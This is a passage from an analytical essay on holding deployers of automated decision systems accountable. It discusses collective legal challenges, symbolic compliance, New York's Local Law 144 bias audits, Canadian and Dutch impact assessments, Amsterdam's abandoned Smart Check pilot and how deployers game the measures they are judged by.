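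A plan published in July 2026 assigns an official and a date to each missing protection, so North Carolina may close the gap. The study mostly measures what documents permit, and can't show how often people would use a right if they had one. Its questions are also about what "a person" can do, and a state could give each resident the right to notice, challenge and correction without letting a union or a charity bring a case on behalf of a thousand of them.

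In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI and found that how people challenged a system depended heavily on who they were. People who had suffered an immediate loss tended to file complaints or sue. Public-interest groups brought class actions, approached regulators and ran campaigns, often over harms spread too widely for one person to pursue. Unions and employees sometimes acted before any harm had occurred, through boycotts and dissent at work. Regulators could also be challengers when a company lay beyond their reach. Clearview AI, for example, a facial-recognition company with no offices or assets in the EU, has not complied with European fines.

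Pi and colleagues also categorise how organisations respond. They may deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict people's ability to complain, defend the algorithm, avoid scrutiny, or delay and make small concessions. Uber's figure of 126 drivers could count as playing down the harm. But an organisation that says the harm was small is sometimes right, and the categories don't help determine when.

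The 43 cases can't show how often collective challenges succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented, high-impact disputes. But the researchers still offer useful advice: they suggest basing a challenge on people's procedural rights as well as on technical faults, and keeping up pressure after a victory. Idaho illustrates both points. The class won protection because the letters were inadequate, before anyone had proved the formula unsound, and the settlement left years of work to do.

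### Whether representatives speak for the people affected

An organisation that brings a case may want something different from the people it claims to help. A charity may prefer a famous precedent to a quick payment, while a lawyer paid from the settlement may prefer the payment. The people affected may also disagree among themselves. A group of 171 drivers can't speak for drivers who have never had a complaint against them and may be glad that Uber quickly suspends colleagues who take needless detours.

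Past and future claimants can also have opposing interests. Suppose the invented agency offers each of the 1,500 people refused under the tax-record rule an extra €500 if their lawyers stop asking it to change the rule. Most of them might accept, because they have already had their bad year. The people the agency will refuse next year are not yet part of the group, and nobody represents them in the negotiations.

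How well a group represents claimants matters less when it challenges a rule's legality than when it proposes a replacement. Even an unrepresentative charity can usefully ask a court whether the tax-record rule breaks the law, because the answer doesn't depend on how many claimants dislike the rule. Deciding what should replace it is different, because each alternative will suit some claimants better than others. Twala respected this difference to some extent by leaving the new amounts to ministers.

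Courts can also protect members from their representatives. A judge can reject a settlement that trades away future claimants' interests, let people leave the group, and appoint separate lawyers for members whose interests conflict. An organisation can show whom it has consulted. In the South African case, many grant recipients gave sworn statements about the errors and missing payments they had experienced. These statements don't prove that all 8 million recipients agreed with every demand, but few of them would have had the money or time to sue alone.

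People outside the group may also lose. South Africa's Treasury argued that a larger grant would come at the expense of other public spending. The patients or pupils who might be affected were not in court, but the government could and did speak for them. The possible harm to outsiders is a good reason for judges to hear evidence about cost before they order spending, but a weak reason to refuse to hear the case.

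### Whether litigation is too slow

The South African case had lasted 40 months by November 2026 without a final ruling. During a case that long, the invented agency would wrongly refuse another 5,000 people because of the tax-record rule. Some would lose their homes before the court ruled. The agency might also have replaced its software by then, so the judges would be ruling on a system it no longer used.

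A pending case can delay reform. South Africa's Department of Social Development has prepared a permanent income-support policy to replace the grant, but Damons reports that the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment before the policy moved forward. The lawsuit is not the only cause of the delay, as the department also had to refine its plans, partly because of doubts about the cost.

Collective pressure can nonetheless work quickly. In April 2022 South Africa lowered the grant's income limit from R595 to R350 a month. This and the other new rules cut approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court in June. The government settled, and by August the limit was R624. In Britain, students protested in August 2020 against grades that an algorithm had assigned in place of their cancelled A-level exams, and the government abandoned those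 grades within days. Universities were about to allocate places, so ministers had little time to wait for a court ruling.

Litigation also makes a government explain itself before any judgment. Twala quotes the Constitutional Court, which said in an earlier case about water supplies that such lawsuits "can exact a detailed accounting from government". The city in that case kept revising its policy during the litigation, which the Court thought beneficial. In Bovens's terms, a court can obtain answers from a deployer years before it imposes any consequences.

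For people who need money this month, temporary orders matter more. Idaho's class kept its protection from cuts while the dispute over the formula continued. A court could similarly order the invented agency to check payslips before refusing anyone based on the tax record. If the agency eventually won, it would have wasted its reviewers' time but would have no payments to recover, because the payslips would still have ruled out people who earned too much.

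## Whether following the procedures is enough

The invented benefits agency could meet all five conditions on paper within a month. It could have a reviewer sign every refusal, issue a policy against reprisals, name an official who may stop the software, print an appeal form and invite some charities to a meeting. Doing what the process requires is called procedural compliance, but the 2,000 people the agency wrongly refused might still get nothing. There are at least three views of what such compliance proves.

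### Three views of procedure

On the procedural view, a system is accountable if its deployer follows fair procedures set in advance. The best argument for this view is that people who disagree about outcomes can still agree on whether the deployer followed the procedures. The agency and a claimants' charity may never agree on whether a sister's help with the rent counts as income, or therefore on how many refusals were wrong. But they can agree on whether a claimant received a notice, reasons and a hearing before someone who had no part in the refusal. An inspector can check those things without taking sides on welfare policy. Procedures set in advance also stop the agency from giving a proper hearing only to claimants it likes, and they can make unwelcome decisions easier to accept, which is part of Abiri's case for them.

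According to the results view, procedures are necessary, but following them doesn't show that a system is accountable unless they can change results. A hearing, for example, is worth having because the person running it might reach a different decision. A procedure meets this standard if it would probably correct a wrong decision, even if wrong decisions are rare.

On the monitoring view, procedures substitute for monitoring quality directly. Caputo explains that American administrative law came to rely on them because judges and legislators could rarely check an expert agency's reasoning about railway rates or air pollution. Instead, they checked whether the agency had kept a record, given reasons and disclosed its evidence. These requirements accumulated over time. When the United States recently revised its limit for fine particles in the air, the agency took three years to change one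 number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble where the statute asks for a "concise general statement".

Caputo thinks AI could make it much easier for courts, legislators and the public to examine an agency's evidence and assumptions. For software that agencies use themselves, he proposes a dossier that documents each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update amounted to a change in the rule, the agency would have to go through a new process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

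The monitoring view suits software better than it suits officials. An auditor can run the same program on 10,000 old files overnight, change one detail in each and run it again, whereas an official can't decide the same case twice as if she had never seen it. Caputo is more cautious than the strongest version of this view. He acknowledges that his audits would still rest on procedures, and he treats a fuller review of whether agencies' decisions are right as a more speculative possibility.

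### How compliance becomes symbolic

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the best-known account of how an organisation can satisfy a law without achieving its purpose. Her *Working Law* (2016) concerns American employers and civil rights, and the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A legislature imposes a vague duty. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but gave them little guidance on what to do about it.
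2. Employers create visible structures. Their lawyers and personnel officers write anti-discrimination policies, open grievance offices and run training courses, partly because other employers do.
3. People accept the structures as proof. Managers, consultants and many employees come to regard an employer with a grievance office as one that obeys the law, whatever happens to the grievances.
4. Regulators and courts defer to the structures. A judge infers from an employer's policy that it didn't discriminate, without asking how well the policy works.

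By the fourth step, employers have helped to define the law that binds them, which Edelman calls "legal endogeneity". In 1998, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Employers commonly cite a complaints procedure as evidence of such care. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures.

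A structure that is "symbolic" in Edelman's sense can also work well, so that study doesn't show that the structures failed whenever judges relied on them. But when a structure's existence is enough to satisfy the court, an employer gains little by making it work.

A requirement for "meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions could easily develop in the same way. Agencies would install an approval screen and send reviewers on a course, vendors would sell both, and an understaffed regulator would accept a screenshot and a training certificate as evidence. Albiston and colleagues report from a 2024 workshop that many organisations already practise "symbolic compliance" with software rules, meaning that what they do doesn't match their public claims or audit reports. The claim comes from discussion among researchers, officials and industry representatives, who didn't count the organisations.

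Edelman's account is also a problem for the monitoring view. An audit is a visible structure too, and if courts defer to agencies that audit their software, judges may start to check only that an audit took place. Caputo's answer depends on the standards the audit must meet. New York City has tried requiring audits without such standards.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

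The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that figure, though it might then face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

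Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and one could avoid the law by treating the score as one factor among several.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, but they couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Those employers may not have used an automated tool, may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an organisation is complying. Checking procedures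 was supposed to be easier than judging outcomes, but outsiders couldn't check them here.

The published audits are a poor guide to the unpublished ones, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8 in the 13 distinct audit reports that the students' study examined. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for a year's violation at $547,500 and notes that discrimination cases can cost much more.

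Missing data can also hide a problem. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and showed that many tools might violate the four-fifths rule, depending on the demographics of the applicants whose data were missing. Suppose that in their example another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. If all 50 were men, the tool selected 40 per cent of each sex, and the ratio is 1. If all 50 were women, it selected 50 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.67. An audit that leaves these applicants out reports 0.8 in both cases.

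New York City's Local Law 144 on AI hiring gives candidates no right to sue, and the city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce it. The New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from the compliance website RiskTemplate. DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

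Defenders of the procedural view can fairly reply that these were bad procedures, because employers decided whether the rules applied to them and rejected candidates got no hearing. Local Law 144 is harder to explain on the monitoring view because it does require someone to measure results, though it doesn't require anyone to act on them. None of these studies establishes whether the law has reduced discrimination, and *Null Compliance* argues that researchers can't find out because of the discretion employers have.

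### What impact assessments leave out

Canadian federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using automated decision systems. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment for software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it, and only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written answer. The immigration department's answers produced an impact level of 2 out of 4, or moderate. The department also rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

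The department had designed the system with some care. The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it never refuses anyone. Officers make all the refusals, and they don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, so they have less reason to be suspicious of an application it has marked as complex. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the decision tree model and praised its transparency. It also suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

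To compare this with applicants' experience, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read those in three groups specific to visitor visas, about 5 per cent of the total. Applicants were trying to work out the officers' criteria from one another's cases. One asked why an officer had refused a friend a transit visa, citing insufficient finances, when the friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Among those still waiting, one applicant had seen the official processing time rise to 400 days, and another wanted her parents to be with her when her baby was born in November.

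The assessment gave little weight to such waits. Das and colleagues add that automatic approval mostly speeds up simple applications, so people with complicated cases, who already wait longest, benefit least. The assessment mentions tests for gender bias but contains little about nationality, which many applicants suspected was important. It also refers to several documents the public can't read.

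This is better evidence about the assessment than about the software. About 160 posts by people who chose to write on Reddit can't show how applicants generally fare. None of the posters could tell whether the software or a shortage of officers had delayed their application. The sorting may well treat people fairly, but a reader of the completed assessment couldn't establish that either, because the assessment doesn't compare waiting times by nationality.

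A Dutch study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem in an unnamed municipality's public register of algorithms. The study focused on the register's entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. Its eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them also drew maps of the system and its safeguards.

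The register confirmed that the municipality had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights and data protection, but its entry was only "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", without the findings. The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which included a question about the measures of error used to evaluate Avola. The answer was that "it happens, but it is so marginal that no number can be attached", but nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them.

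De Troya and colleagues then traced how every safeguard could fail in turn. A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation that relies on an outdated record. The complaints department deals with that case without looking for others like it. The ombudsman asks how the municipality checked the program, and receives an assessment that mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them. A campaign group considers going to court but lacks the evidence. Everyone involved could follow the procedure, and the claimant would still lose her benefit.

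These are scenarios, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. They suggest that the municipality gave thin answers because it lacked expertise or resources. They also cite earlier research that found registers useful as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", which makes organisations list their systems and think about the risks. The form's question about errors was useful in the same way, even though the answer was unsatisfactory, because anyone who obtains the assessment can see that the municipality had no figure.

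Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for testing a document like this: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. A document that answers only the first two has the weakness they found in North Carolina's rules. Inventories and published plans may win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision, which they call "legitimacy before protection" and present as a risk for researchers to test. The Dutch register describes a complaints procedure, but one participant could not tell from it what the municipality would do with a complaint.

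### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed software called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to a 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city took unusual care. It chose a model whose workings its staff could inspect, left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. When an early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, the developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project, but the city went ahead.

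In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. The software was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

A defender of the procedural view can point out that the city planned a pilot, ran it and accepted the result, so the safeguards stopped a bad system before the city adopted it. But a supporter of the monitoring view can say that the project had passed all the consultations and the tests on old data, and was stopped only because the city measured live results.

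Both are right about part of what happened. The measurement was decisive, but the city made it because its plan included a pilot, and the result mattered because someone with the power to end the project was willing to do so. Without the pilot, the city would have discovered the bias later, if at all. The pilot was therefore a good procedure on the results view. The consultation with welfare recipients looks much weaker, since the city heard their objection to the whole project and continued anyway. The decision to stop also doesn't show that applicants now get fair treatment, because caseworkers are handling their applications again and may also be biased.

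### Two invented agencies

Suppose two agencies, Alder and Birch, each decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, and the software at each wrongly refuses 2,000 people.

Alder completes every form, publishes an impact assessment, has a trained reviewer sign each refusal, and explains in every letter how to appeal. Of the 2,000 people wrongly refused, 200 appeal. Alder sends each of them a reasoned reply within two weeks and upholds all 200 refusals. Birch publishes nothing and doesn't accept appeals, but a staff team re-examines every refusal within a week, finds all 2,000 errors and pays the claimants.

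Most people would rather depend on Birch, yet the procedural view seems to imply that Alder is accountable and Birch is not. A defender of that view could reply that a process that upholds 200 wrong refusals out of 200 only resembles a fair procedure. She would be right, but she knows this only because the example states that the refusals were wrong. Alder's files would show her only 200 prompt, well-reasoned replies. If she judges whether the procedure was fair by its results, she has adopted the results view.

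The monitoring view favours Birch, but the example gives us information that monitoring would have to discover. Birch's claimants can't find out how good the team is, and they depend on Birch's goodwill, as the slave in Pettit's example depends on the master's kindness. A new director might disband the team next year to save money.

An outside body could fix this by re-deciding a sample of Birch's refusals every year, publishing the error rate and ordering changes if that rate was too high. This would monitor quality directly, but it would also be a procedure, with a duty on Birch to take part and a forum that could question it and impose consequences. The monitoring view is therefore more convincing as an argument about which procedures to require than as an argument for requiring none.

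On the results view, neither agency is accountable, because Alder's procedures change nothing and Birch has none. This seems right, although it doesn't reflect how much worse Alder is for claimants. Accountability isn't the only thing that matters, so a government that could afford to reform only one of the agencies should start with Alder.

The results view needs refining, because an appeal procedure can change results without reversing any decisions if staff take more care knowing that a claimant might appeal. Alder might have made 3,000 wrong refusals without its forms. An evaluator could test for this effect by introducing appeals in some offices before others and comparing their error rates. A deployer that claims its procedures work by deterrence should be willing to run such a test.

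### Paper forms and working facts

For each of the five conditions, a deployer can produce a document to show that it has met the condition. The table pairs each document with a fact that would be hard to explain if the condition were not working.

| Condition | Paper form | Fact that would show it working |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment with adequate resources | A trained reviewer's signature on every refusal | Reviewers correct most of the wrong refusals in a sample that outsiders have re-decided, and leave most of the right ones alone |
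| Protection from retaliation | A policy that forbids reprisals | Over several years, staff who override or report the system keep their jobs and win promotion as often as comparable colleagues, and claimants who appeal don't lose other payments |
| Effective control | An organisation chart that names who may change or stop the system | In a real case or an unannounced drill, that person suspends a faulty rule within days while other payments continue |
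| Correction and redress | An appeal form and a deadline for replies | Most people harmed by a known error have their money back, including those who never appealed |
| Collective challenge | Minutes of a consultation meeting | A group has obtained the data behind a rule, and the deployer has either changed the rule or defended it successfully before an independent body |

Some of these facts are ambiguous on their own. A company with no complaints of retaliation may treat its staff well or terrify them, so the table compares careers instead of counting complaints. In a small office, the comparison would involve too few people to prove much, and an outside interviewer who promised confidentiality might learn more. The last row has to allow for a deployer successfully defending its rule, because a group can be mistaken about a rule. If only changing the rule could prove that collective challenge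 worked, the deployer would have to give in to bad objections as well as good ones.

The drill in the third row is the easiest to overlook. An agency may go years without needing to suspend anything, so it has no record showing that it can. It could practise with a harmless rule, such as one that decides which of two standard letters to send, and time how long the change takes. If the change takes four months because the vendor has to write the code, the agency doesn't control the system in the way its organisation chart shows.

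The documents are still useful. A reviewer who loses her bonus needs a written policy to cite, and a claimant needs a set deadline. The documents are also easy to check, so an inspector can start with them. If an agency has no appeal form, it probably has no working appeals, though having a form doesn't guarantee them. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect any "human in the loop" has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it, and an inspector could ask the same about every row.

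### Whether deployers would game the facts

Once regulators reward a measurement, the people being measured have a reason to improve the figure without improving what it represents. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Deployers are well placed to improve figures this way because they hold most of the data.

Suppose a regulator tells the invented agency to cut its share of wrong refusals from 10 per cent to below 7. Of the 20,000 claims it would refuse, 2,000 of them wrongly, the agency could mark 5,000 as "awaiting information", including 1,000 of the wrong refusals. It would then report 15,000 refusals, of which 1,000 were wrong, or 6.7 per cent. It would meet the target, but the same 2,000 people would still not be paid.

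The regulator could respond by counting everyone who was entitled to the benefit and hadn't received it within six weeks, whatever the status of the file. The agency might then make it harder to apply. The South African court found that the online-only process for the relief grant had this effect. To detect such a barrier, the regulator would need to survey people who have never applied, which costs more than checking the agency's files.

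Measures can also miss the problem without anybody cheating. For tools that score candidates, Local Law 144 compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this can't reliably detect bias, because the comparison doesn't account for how scores are distributed above and below that point. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

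Deployers also have some discretion over what to measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the New York rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An employer could therefore pick whichever looks better. Gerchick and colleagues describe concerns about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that produce favourable figures. They also noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. This may have been done only for tidiness, but it made it harder to see whether a tool was getting worse.

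Several precautions would make gaming harder. An outside body should choose the sample and re-decide the cases, because a deployer that picks its own files will pick ones that make it look good. The outside body should also keep the earlier results and use several measures that are hard to game at the same time. In the example above, marking claims as pending lowers the share of wrong refusals but lengthens the average wait, so a regulator that watched both figures would notice. The regulator could also change some of the measures each year without warning, although this would make trends harder to follow.

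A determined deployer could eventually get around these checks, but forms are even easier to get around. Alder's reviewers can sign every refusal without opening a file. To get a low error rate in a sample of cases that someone else chose and decided again, Alder would have to alter its records, corrupt the auditor or make fewer mistakes, and the last may be the easiest.

Cost is a more serious difficulty than gaming for small organisations. The Dutch municipality struggled to complete one assessment properly, and it could hardly pay for drills, surveys and career comparisons as well. It might do better to answer fewer questions and have somebody from another municipality re-decide 60 of its refusals. If six were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 5 and 20 per cent. The ombudsman could ask about that figure, even though the range is wide.
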